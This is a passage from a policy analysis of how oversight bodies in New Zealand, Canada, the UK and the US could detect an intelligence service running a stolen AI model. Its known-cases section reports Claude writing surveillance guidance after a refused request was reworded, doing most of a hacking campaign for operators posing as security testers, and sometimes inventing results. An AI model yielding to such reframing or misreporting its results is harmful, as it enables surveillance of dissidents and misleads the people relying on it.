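EPIC is mainly concerned with which uses are allowed and Nguyen with whether the technology works, so their assessments conflict less than they seem to. A thoroughly tested model can still be used to sort the messages of people the service had no good reason to watch. Testing would catch a mistranslation, but the rules on rights govern the decision to read the messages, and EPIC's comparison of the two public texts is accurate on those rules. However, EPIC concluded too early that nothing had replaced the framework, because the governance policy was not due until September. If that policy is secret, neither side can now prove its case.

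Nguyen thought the memorandum left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. Horowitz doubted whether people would trust this administration to carry out a policy that depends on officials respecting checks and balances. Both wanted Congress to act, and Nguyen proposed writing the safeguards into statute, which would at least stop a new president from removing them without Congress.

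### The United States as State B

Suppose the service in the example is American and uses a copy it made of an allied country's company's unreleased model to sort intercepted messages. This use meets the test of scope. NSPM-11 covers the service and its use of AI, including a foreign model, and the unpublished policy presumably adds requirements. *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), a notice from ISOO, the office that oversees classification, also gives guidance on using AI with classified information, which would normally include the intercepts.

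The executive branch also has powers to oversee its own services. The service's head can order an internal review, and the Committee on National Security Systems can issue directives. Under NSPM-12, the director of the NSA may examine national security systems for their vulnerability to foreign spying, after informing the chief information officer of the agency concerned. These examinations are meant to find security weaknesses, so an examiner who came across the model would have no clear duty to ask whether the service had stolen it. If the service is the NSA, its own director would be the examiner. Congressional committees and inspectors general have separate powers under other laws.

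The inventory required by NSPM-12 would reveal little. Each agency must list its national security systems every year and make the list available to the NSA's director, but the list need only give the number of systems of each kind. The copied model could be running on a system that the agency had counted for years. NSM-25's inventory of AI uses would have been more informative, but it is unclear whether the new policy kept it. A contractor who helped install the model might tell Congress, but Crowell & Moring reports that a presidential order of 20 November 2026 makes this harder. Contractors must now immediately inform the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and follow its instructions to withhold communications that it considers privileged.

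The rules less clearly cover the influence campaign. Posts by invented people do not censor anyone, and even if "embedding ideological bias" included them, that limit, read literally, applies only to American AI. The general duty to respect constitutional rights would protect Americans more than readers abroad. Under NSM-25, the campaign could have counted as high-impact because of its risks to international norms or democratic values, and the service would then have had to assess those risks first.

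In the fraud case, the rules depend partly on which computer runs the model. If the FBI sends bank records to the service and the model analyses them on a national security system, the unpublished policy governs the analysis. If the FBI runs a copy on an ordinary office system, OMB's public rules for civilian AI apply instead, and the Homeland Security order also applies if the model came from DeepSeek. A service that wanted to keep the model secret would have good reason to choose the first arrangement and send back only a list of suspicious transfers.

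## Bodies that oversee intelligence services

Several democracies give an outside body access to their intelligence services' secret files. Such bodies might discover the stolen model even if no AI law covered it, so they are the strongest objection to the claim that nobody would look. Unlike Chinese internal supervision or the chain of command under NSPM-11, they are separate from the organisation that runs the model.

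Oversight bodies in New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom have started to examine AI. They focus mainly on how it affects the people whose data the services hold, a group that does not include a foreign company whose model has been taken.

### New Zealand's review of its two agencies

Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies, the NZSIS (a security service) and the GCSB (which intercepts communications), use AI or plan to use it. His August 2024 research report described AI rules in New Zealand and abroad, possible uses of AI in intelligence work, and the difficulties of overseeing them. A classified report then covered the agencies' actual systems and how they assess, approve and deploy them. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) is a public summary of the classified report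 that leaves out the technical details.

He found that the agencies had approached AI cautiously. Neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or disorganised collections of data for people to analyse, and staff seemed to understand that somebody had to check the results. An internal group of technical and legal specialists was to develop a risk framework and a central record of the systems in use.

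Sorting intercepted messages, as in the example, is work of this kind. Human checking is a weaker safeguard there than it sounds, because an analyst who reads the messages the model marked does not see the others.

New Zealand's intelligence law does not mention AI, so whether a use is lawful depends on what the agency does with the AI. An agency can test a tool on dummy data without authorisation, but it needs an intelligence warrant if it uses AI to assist covert surveillance in a private place. According to Horsley, that warrant "would authorise the intrusion, not the use of AI as such". Whoever considers the request will therefore assess the surveillance, and may never learn which model will process the recordings.

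In an earlier investigation, the same inspector-general reported in March 2024 that the GCSB had hosted a foreign partner's signals-intelligence system from 2013 to 2020 without telling its minister. An oversight body can therefore investigate where a system came from and publish the result, but the public learned of this system about four years after it had stopped running.

### Canada's access to documents and systems

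Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency began a similar review on 27 October 2025. In a letter to the prime minister and twelve other ministers, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), the agency said it will examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. It wants a baseline for later reviews and a list of gaps and risks that need more attention. The letter gives no date for a report.

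NSIRA has a legal right to all information the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences. It can ask for documents, explanations, interviews and access to systems, and the review may include independent inspections of some technical systems.

These inspections could matter a great deal in the example, because an engineer who found an unusually capable model on a classified server would expect a contract, a licence or a record of a download. If there was none, the engineer could ask how the service had obtained the model. A reviewer who only read policies and interviewed managers would be less likely to notice that the records were missing. The exception for Cabinet confidences might still hide the political decision to steal the model, if ministers had discussed it in Cabinet.

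The review also covers more than spy agencies. The letter went to the heads of the federal police, the tax agency and the financial intelligence centre, among others. If the police used the service's model in a fraud investigation, the same reviewers could question both organisations and compare their answers.

### The British commissioner and the technology panel

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how about 600 public authorities use covert powers, such as interception and hacking. The Commissioner and other senior judges, the Judicial Commissioners, approve many warrants in advance, and inspectors check afterwards how the authorities used them. The Commissioner's office (IPCO) authorised over 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024 and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

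In 2024, IPCO defined its interest in AI as covering systems that help the authorities apply for a power, carry out an authorised activity, analyse the data they obtain, or manage the storage, sharing and deletion of that data. The definition includes AI features in ordinary commercial software as well as systems that an agency builds itself. A stolen model that sorts intercepted messages clearly falls within it. But IPCO (2025) says it mainly wants to know whether AI increases the number of people the authorities can investigate, and how AI changes the intrusion on privacy. An inspector could answer both questions without learning where the model came from.

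A Technology Advisory Panel helps the judges and inspectors with technical matters. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes six members, half academics and half technology experts with backgrounds in the defence industry or the intelligence services. IPCO contracts each member for 20 days a year, although the chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more. Panel members join inspections and help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers.

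In April 2025 the panel published a list of questions for judging whether an AI model is the right tool for a task. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) follows a model through four stages:

- At the concept stage, users consider why AI is better than a simpler automated method, and what harm false positives and false negatives would cause.
- During development, they look at the training and test data, including its sensitivity, biases and origin.
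- In operation, they check whether the live data resembles the data used in testing, and whether people can realistically inspect the results.
- When they exploit the results, they consider who receives them, whether they feed into another model, and how staff report harm.

The aid is voluntary and is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality. IPCO (2025) notes that the panel's advice cannot constrain a Judicial Commissioner's decision.

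Britain's IPCO has a small budget compared with the intelligence agencies it inspects. The government allocated it £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before. Computer Weekly puts the combined budget of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the three main intelligence agencies, at £4.5 billion in 2024–25. IPCO's budget limits how many systems experts can examine closely, and IPCO warned that further cuts could reduce the frequency or depth of its inspections.

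### Privacy International's criticism

Privacy International gave a much less favourable account of British law in November 2026. According to the group, the agencies have exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also found serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on surveillance. It wants clear bans on some uses of AI, especially automated decisions.

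Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* argues that existing safeguards are insufficient, partly because models can learn and retain large amounts of information and their reasoning is opaque. If the service in the example retrained its stolen model on intercepted messages and deleted them when the legal time limit expired, the model might still retain some of what it had learned from them. An inspector who checked only the message store would not detect this.

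Privacy International could not use freedom-of-information requests to get documents from the agencies, so it inferred some uses from what is known about British police forces and foreign agencies. IPCO's inspectors have seen the classified files and report generally good compliance.

An agency can comply with a law that has gaps, so both accounts may be right. IPCO described the legislation as a "complex patchwork" that is difficult to apply and oversee, and called for longer-term reform. It also identified a gap between regulators. The agencies need not report a serious personal data breach to the data protection regulator if the breach also counts as an error under the surveillance law. IPCO hears about such errors but has no power to enforce data protection law.

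### Records and honest answers

An oversight body can demand only documents that exist, and it relies on officials to identify many of them. Horsley found guidance on AI spread across the New Zealand agencies' document systems and warned that vital information might become scattered as the number of tools grew. He wanted each tool to have one authoritative, current and easily found source of information. He also found gaps in the documentation, particularly on risks, though the agencies were already filling some of those gaps.

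In 2023 Britain's IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, laptops and similar equipment. Each agency was missing a considerable number of devices that might have held classified material, some of it possibly top secret, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO attributed this to a previous lack of robust tracking systems. A portable drive can hold a model's weights, so an agency with poor records of its drives might not know how many copies of a model it had.

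Since 2024, British law has had a separate regime for datasets that an agency consults on someone else's computers without keeping a copy. According to IPCO, auditing this access may be technically impossible or very undesirable, because a log on the outside system could reveal whom the agency was interested in. A stolen model on the agency's own server is easier to audit, since the agency controls the logs and no outsider sees them.

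Complete records do not help if officials mislead the reviewer. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had given IPCO false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent, and that IPCO had changed a draft report as a result. According to Computer Weekly, IPCO told the BBC that it had been "misled". Officials concealing a stolen model would have a stronger motive to mislead, because a leak from the oversight body could alert State A.

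Inspectors can also discover documents that an authority did not intend to show them. During an inspection of the British Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO learned of assessments that some applications for covert activity overseas explicitly cited. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over, and the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal in July 2024, arguing that the documents fell outside the Commissioner's remit. No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. The Commissioner then made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and the next Foreign Secretary released the documents that September.

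The inspectors used their legal power to obtain the assessments, though it took about ten months. They knew to ask for them only because the applications mentioned them. If an application had described the stolen model only as "an existing analytical system", nothing in it would have prompted the request.

### What a reviewer can do about a breach

An oversight body that can inspect an intelligence service's files cannot necessarily stop its operations. Canada's review agency makes findings and recommendations that the government may reject. In the UK, a Judicial Commissioner can refuse to approve a warrant, but an inspector who later objects to something often has to rely on the agency or a minister to change it.

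A dispute about telephone and internet records shows the limits of oversight. An official code forbade agencies to invite telecoms companies to disclose such records voluntarily under exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ read the paragraph narrowly and made arrangements with companies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner rightly rejected their interpretation and concluded that both had made an error. But he also accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, and the government loosened the rule by removing the paragraph from the next version of the code.

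The Dutch oversight committee, the CTIVD, can make binding decisions on complaints. In 2022 it upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the country's two intelligence services to delete five bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to the services. The law set a time limit for deciding which data was relevant, but the services had declared whole datasets relevant and kept them for longer.

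A body with this power could order a service to stop using a model if it found that the use broke the law the body enforces. The Dutch complaint succeeded because the law limited the keeping of data about people. A reviewer who objected to a stolen model would need a comparable rule about software. Without one, the reviewer's strongest objection would probably be that the model made too many mistakes or was too intrusive.

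### Congressional committees and inspectors general in the United States

The National Security Act requires US intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones. Stealing a leading model from an allied country's company would arguably be significant. However, the agency is the first to judge whether an activity is significant, and committee members cannot easily challenge an omission they do not know about.

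The influence campaign would have to meet a stricter rule. American law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written finding and normally report it to both committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence, so the theft and the sorting of messages would probably not need a finding. A finding for the campaign might describe its aims and methods without naming the software that wrote the posts.

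Inspectors general work inside the agencies but report both to their agency's head and to Congress. They can examine records, interview staff and take complaints from employees. The CIA's director may stop an investigation by the CIA's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once, including the Defense Department's.

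### Whether the theft would need a warrant

An outsider would have the best chance of learning where the model came from when the service asked for permission to hack the company. If State B were the UK, this hacking would normally be a crime unless the service had legal authority. The Investigatory Powers Act requires a warrant for much of the hacking connected with the UK, for example because the officers work from there. A minister issues the warrant, normally only after a Judicial Commissioner approves it.

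That warrant requirement covers hacking to obtain communications, private information or data about equipment. A cautious service would probably apply for a warrant before hacking to obtain model weights. Weights are not messages or facts about anyone's private life, but the Act's definition of communications includes "data of any description".

Where the requirement does not apply, the Foreign Secretary can authorise acts abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 without a Judicial Commissioner's prior approval. IPCO reviews these authorisations afterwards and, under a limited waiver, can see the government's legal advice on them. The documents that the Foreign Office withheld in 2023 related to such authorisations.

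| Step, if State B were the UK | Permission probably needed | What the request would probably disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the company and copying the weights | Hacking warrant, or a section 7 authorisation | The target and the reason for the operation, unless the permission covers a broad class of acts |
| Intercepting the messages | Interception warrant | Whose messages or what purposes, and how the service will protect the material |
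| Running the copied model on messages already held | None specifically for the model | Nothing, unless the interception request mentions the model |
| Retraining the model on a large personal dataset | Warrant or authorisation for the dataset | The kind of data and perhaps its intended use |
| Writing posts for the influence campaign | None for the writing; perhaps section 7 for acts abroad | The operation's aim, but not necessarily the software |

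An application for the break-in would have to explain why it was necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to do without saying that the service wanted a copy of a model. The judge or minister might consider the model's value, the risk of discovery, and the chance of copying employees' private messages along with the weights. They might pay much less attention to what the service would do with the model later.

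Overseers could learn less from broad permissions. A section 7 authorisation may cover a described class of acts and need not name each target. IPCO reviewed "thematic" warrants, which can cover several targets at once, because authorities had inconsistently interpreted the categories these warrants permit. If a permission covered foreign technology companies in general, its file might not mention the company in State A.

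Canada's signals-intelligence agency can do foreign intelligence work that would break another country's law if a minister authorises it and an independent commissioner, normally a retired judge, approves the authorisation. American agencies need a court order mainly for surveillance that takes place inside the United States or targets Americans, so they usually do not need one to break into a foreign company's servers abroad.

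The service may be able to avoid requesting authorisation. Under the approach Horsley describes, a New Zealand agency could download an open-weight model without authorisation because doing so is lawful and intrudes on nobody. Receiving a stolen copy from a partner would also let the agency avoid breaking in itself, although it might raise other legal questions.

### The third-party rule

Intelligence services usually share secrets under the third-party rule, which bars the recipient from passing them on without the supplier's consent. The rule encourages sharing because a service can help a partner without losing control of who learns about its sources. But if an oversight body counts as a third party, the recipient can refuse to show it the material.

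Suppose the service of another country, State C, steals the model and gives a copy to State B's service. An inspector in State B finds no warrant for a break-in and asks where the model came from. The service replies that it cannot answer without State C's permission. The inspector can still examine how State B uses the model, but may never learn about the theft. In the original example, State B's own service stole the weights, so the rule gives it no such excuse.

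In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the government to withhold a list of search terms from a parliamentary inquiry. The American NSA had supplied the list to Germany's foreign-intelligence service, the BND. The court gave more weight to secrecy and cooperation with the United States than to the inquiry's interest in the list. In 2020, ruling on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad, the same court required lawmakers to make sure that the third-party rule did not obstruct independent oversight. A government can meet this requirement by agreeing with partners in advance that the oversight body does not count as a third party.

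British law leaves a related gap. GCHQ receives reports from foreign partners that may contain confidential information, such as a client's discussions with a lawyer. If GCHQ had obtained the same information under its own warrant, it would have had to notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek approval. The Commissioner's legal remit does not cover such material when it comes from partners. GCHQ refers it to a Judicial Commissioner voluntarily, and IPCO has asked the government to put the practice into law. Neither the practice nor the proposal concerns software that partners supply.

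Oversight bodies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also meet each year to compare their methods. If State B and State C both belonged to this group, an inspector in each country might know half of the facts. Secrecy laws would normally stop the inspectors from exchanging files.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

If State B belongs to the Council of Europe, its surveillance must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. Under the European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch and Others v the United Kingdom* (2021), governments may collect large volumes of messages only with safeguards at every stage.

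The court divided bulk interception into stages. A service first collects messages and data about them, then searches them automatically, then has analysts examine some of them, and finally keeps, uses or shares the results. The intrusion on privacy increases with each stage. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, after considering its purpose and scope. An independent authority must then supervise each stage, and people must have access to an effective review afterwards. The court also required services to keep detailed records at each stage.

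The old British system failed because ministers authorised interception without independent approval, their warrants did not describe the types of search term that analysts would use, and search terms linked to particular people did not need prior internal approval.

The service would use the stolen model mainly to choose which messages analysts will read. The judgment concerns search terms such as email addresses and sets no rules for language models. But a supervisor cannot judge whether a selection is necessary and proportionate without knowing roughly how the service makes it. There is therefore a good argument that the service must tell the supervisor what kind of model it uses, what instructions it gives the model and how often the model makes mistakes. The argument for disclosing which company trained the model is much weaker, because the name adds little to an assessment of the intrusion.

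Foreigners may also be able to rely on the convention. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v the United Kingdom* (2023), two people living outside the UK complained about possible interception by British agencies. The court held that the convention applied because the agencies would have intercepted, searched and examined the messages in the UK. If State B's model sorts messages in State B, the people whose messages it sorts could make the same argument.

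Complainants don't necessarily need proof that the service read their messages. The court has accepted remedies open to anyone who suspects surveillance, provided the reviewing body is independent and can see secret evidence. The UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal works this way. A complaint might lead it to ask how the service selected a message, though the complainant would probably receive little explanation.

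The company in State A is in a weaker position. The convention protects property as well as privacy, and the court has treated intellectual property as property. But the company would have to persuade the court that a theft from servers in State A fell within State B's jurisdiction, which the ruling on messages searched inside the UK does not settle.

### Oversight of the influence campaign and the fraud case

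Surveillance oversight is poorly suited to the influence campaign because writing posts does not require anyone's private data. If State B were the UK, IPCO would have a clearer role when officers used interception to choose the audience, or used a fake persona to befriend someone and obtain information. IPCO might learn of the posts themselves only through an authorisation for acts abroad. A parliamentary committee with a general right to question the service could ask about the whole campaign, but its members would first need a reason to ask.

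IPCO can cover the fraud case more easily because it oversees the police as well as the intelligence agencies. Whether the bank records bring the case within its remit depends partly on the definition of communications data, which is unsettled. IPCO thinks electronic payments can generate such data, which police need authorisation to obtain from a telecoms operator. It told the Home Office, the British interior ministry, that parts of a draft code did not reflect the correct legal analysis of financial transaction data.

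IPCO might have little reason to examine the records if detectives got them through a court order to a bank. But if the detectives needed an authorisation for communications data, an inspector could follow the data from the police to the service and ask what the service did with them. The technology panel's questions include whether a model's processes would withstand scrutiny as evidence. Asking this could lead the inspector from the list of suspicious transfers to the stolen model.

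### Whether reviewers ask where a model came from

None of the published AI reviews and guidance from New Zealand, Canada and the UK directly addresses whether a service was entitled to the model it uses. Horsley's public summary covers policies, human checking and records, though the classified report may go further. NSIRA plans to look at how departments define, use and govern AI. That scope could include a model's origin but does not mention it.

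The British aid contains the closest question. When an outside supplier provides data or a trained model, IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel suggests considering what assurances there are about the data's origin and integrity, the supplier's competence and the openness of its methods. The panel adds that retraining a supplier's model could leak data back to the supplier. It expects users to find much of the development information in the warrant papers and the model card, which is the developer's description of a model's training, tests and limits.

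These questions assume a supplier who can answer them, and a service using stolen weights has no such supplier. An inspector who insisted on an answer could therefore discover the theft while checking data quality. But the panel notes that not every question will apply in every case, and a service could reply that it had no supplier.

The break-in method might also leave a record. When GCHQ finds a flaw in a widely used product, officials decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret so the agencies can exploit it. IPCO oversees this procedure, and members of the technology panel have attended inspections of it. If the service had used such a flaw to enter the company's network, a reviewer might see the decision to keep it secret. The file would explain why the flaw was useful for intelligence, but it might not list every company the service later attacked with it.

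## Known cases of security services using foreign models

In the known cases, security services or people working for them used accounts on hosted models, paid for cloud services or downloaded open-weight models. Developers, journalists and a targeted state's cyber defenders discovered these uses, and no regulator in a user's own country appears to have acted on any of them. There is no publicly confirmed case of a security service running stolen weights of a leading model.

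| User | Model and access | Who discovered it | What the supplier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military researchers, 2024 | Meta's Llama, downloaded | Reporters, from the researchers' own paper | Called the use unauthorised |
| Hackers tied to Russian military intelligence, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen, through an American hosting site | Ukraine's computer emergency team | No action reported |
| Israeli military intelligence, 2025 | Microsoft storage and AI services, under contract | Journalists | Disabled some services |
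| Chinese state-sponsored hackers, 2025 | Claude, through accounts | The developer | Banned the accounts |
| Chinese state security bureau, 2026 | Claude, through accounts | The developer | Banned the accounts |
| Iranian security units, 2026 | Claude, through 16 accounts | The developer | Banned the accounts |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service, 2026 | Claude to build a system, an unnamed local model to run it | The developer | Banned the account, but the system kept running |

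Some of these users are not strictly security services. The Chinese researchers worked partly for a military academy, and developers often can't tell an agency from its contractors.

### Accounts on hosted models

The Chinese state security bureau's use of Claude is the clearest example of an intelligence body using a foreign model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights groups, and asked it for the starting point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau then wrote a manual on its method, which included an instruction for Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state.

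Under the earlier analysis of China's Measures, the bureau probably did not break China's rules on generative AI, because its staff used Claude for their own reports and nobody was providing a service to the public. It did break Anthropic's rules. Secrecy rules may have been a bigger problem for the bureau, because it was sending its report templates and the names of its targets to an American company.

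Claude's training to refuse harmful requests gave only partial protection. In a related case, which Anthropic connects to a student at a police academy, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but after the user reworded the request, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Claude also refused explicit requests from two Iranian units to profile people, but it helped build much of their surveillance software. One of the units used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

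Other services have used Claude for hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although it sometimes invented results. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and informing the authorities. It later stopped a Russian-speaking group that had targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic connects that group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign-intelligence service.

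Anthropic could investigate these operations because the requests passed through its servers. If the hackers had used a stolen copy of the model, the victims might still have noticed the intrusions but would have had little chance of identifying which model was used.

People can also use a foreign model without knowing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of silently forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One forwarded request contained live login details tied to a Russian defence agency. Whoever sent it probably thought a Chinese model was answering. Users in that position would find it hard to obey a law that bans particular foreign models, like the American restrictions on DeepSeek.

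### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

In the Israeli case, the user was a paying customer. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Israel's military was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had therefore disabled specified storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith did not name the unit or the AI models. GeekWire, drawing on *The Guardian*'s reporting, identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

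Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the company promises not to look at customers' content when it investigates possible violations. Its reviewers therefore examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails. Microsoft president Brad Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not access. So a cloud company may be technically able to stop a use that its privacy commitments prevent it from discovering.

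Microsoft also acted too late to stop Unit 8200 from moving the data. *The Guardian*'s sources said the unit had moved it out in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to GeekWire. The unit lost some of Microsoft's services but could look for another supplier.

Microsoft stored some of the data in the Netherlands, so European data protection authorities might have had a role. EU law can cover a company that processes data in the EU for a foreign customer. The authorities' power would extend to Microsoft's processing but not to the unit's headquarters in Israel.

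### Downloaded and hosted copies of open-weight models

Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' leading research body. According to The Decoder, the team trained the model on 100,000 records of military conversations. Llama's licence prohibited military use, and Meta called the project unauthorised, but the company had no account to close and could not take the weights back.

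The researchers described ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper, so the project was hardly covert, and the paper does not prove that any military unit adopted the chatbot. The case does confirm that a military institute can adapt a foreign model against the developer's terms. China's Measures would not have stopped the project either, because they expressly exclude research institutions that do not offer the technology to the public.

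An open-weight model gives its user this freedom only when the user runs it privately. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malicious software in emails to government officials. Security Affairs' *LameHug* explains that the software sent written task descriptions to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen turned them into computer commands. The requests went through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models.

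Alibaba had no control over these requests, but Hugging Face could have blocked them once it learned of them. The hackers may have accepted this risk because an ordinary office computer could not run such a large model, and because traffic to a well-known website attracts little attention. They could have avoided the risk by running Qwen on their own server.

CERT-UA linked the software with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, also links it to APT28 but gives no confidence level.

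A more recent Chinese case combined both forms of access. Anthropic found a defence researcher using Claude to write software for suppressing an opponent's air defences. The researcher was linked to institutions including the military academy behind ChatBIT, and had connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts but could not block use of the internal model.

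### The surveillance platform in Mali

The Malian case most closely resembles the first task in the State A and State B example, which is sorting intercepted messages. Anthropic believes that a consultant in Bamako used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. A language model can then write an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

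That language model runs on local computers. Anthropic does not name it, but it is probably foreign, since few countries produce such models. The consultant needed Claude only to design and write the software. Anthropic's ban stopped this work, but the company acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished platform.

Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. The part of the platform that writes dossiers originally included a warrant check, which the consultant later removed. The law applied, and a court had the power to refuse an order, but it would normally know about a search only if the service requested an order. Without the check, officers could search without making a request, leaving the court nothing to review.

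Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web. If he is right, surveillance law addresses the main harm more directly than an AI law would. But a limit on surveillance that relied partly on the cost of reading everyone's messages weakens when a model can read them cheaply.

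### An influence campaign that did not need ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that resembles the example's second task. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments and complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

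The user's reports described hundreds of staff and the use of locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, but it found posts online that matched the campaign. Both models are Chinese, so this is evidence of how a service can replace a foreign model rather than how it uses one. One hosted model's refusal made little difference because the operators had alternatives.

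Social media platforms could act without knowing which model, if any, had written a post. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no views. OpenAI learned how the operation worked internally only because the user had asked its model to edit the reports.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

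In most of the cases so far, users hid from the supplier or ignored its terms. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, the department wanted the terms changed. Both parties were American, but the dispute is the best public evidence of how far a supplier can restrain a security agency.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the two sides failed to agree on Anthropic's limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

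The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to regard Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

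A usage term can restrain a service even when the supplier can't watch what the service does. Anthropic said it couldn't watch what the Pentagon did with its deployed copies of Claude. The Pentagon could have accepted the limits and broken them in secret, but it fought over the wording, which suggests that it expected its own lawyers, officers and contractors to take the contract seriously. It may also have wanted newer models and technical support, which a supplier can withhold.

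But instead of accepting the limits, the department could stop using Claude and buy from a company with fewer conditions, much as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to Amazon. A government can also punish a supplier for insisting on its terms, and NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Suppliers also choose whom their terms protect. A ban on *domestic* mass surveillance would not protect foreigners whose messages an American agency intercepts abroad.

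A service that steals the model hasn't agreed to any terms, so there is no contract for its lawyers to interpret or for the company to refuse to renew, and no account to close. The company might tell the public about the theft, but the copy would still work.

| Means of access | How the supplier might learn of misuse | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted account | Its own monitoring of requests | Close the account and block similar activity |
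| Cloud contract | Business records, or information from outsiders | Disable services |
| Licensed copy on the customer's system | Mainly from the customer or a leak | Withhold updates, support or renewal |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Publications or leaks | Object publicly, with little prospect of enforcing the licence |
| Stolen copy | Discovery of the break-in or a leak | Nothing that affects the copy directly |

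### Stolen weights and undiscovered cases

The closest confirmed activity to stealing a model's weights is distillation, which only imitates the model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes an American advisory on distillation. The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers an allegation that such imitations serve military AI. Even if this is true, a military that uses an imitation is not running the original weights.

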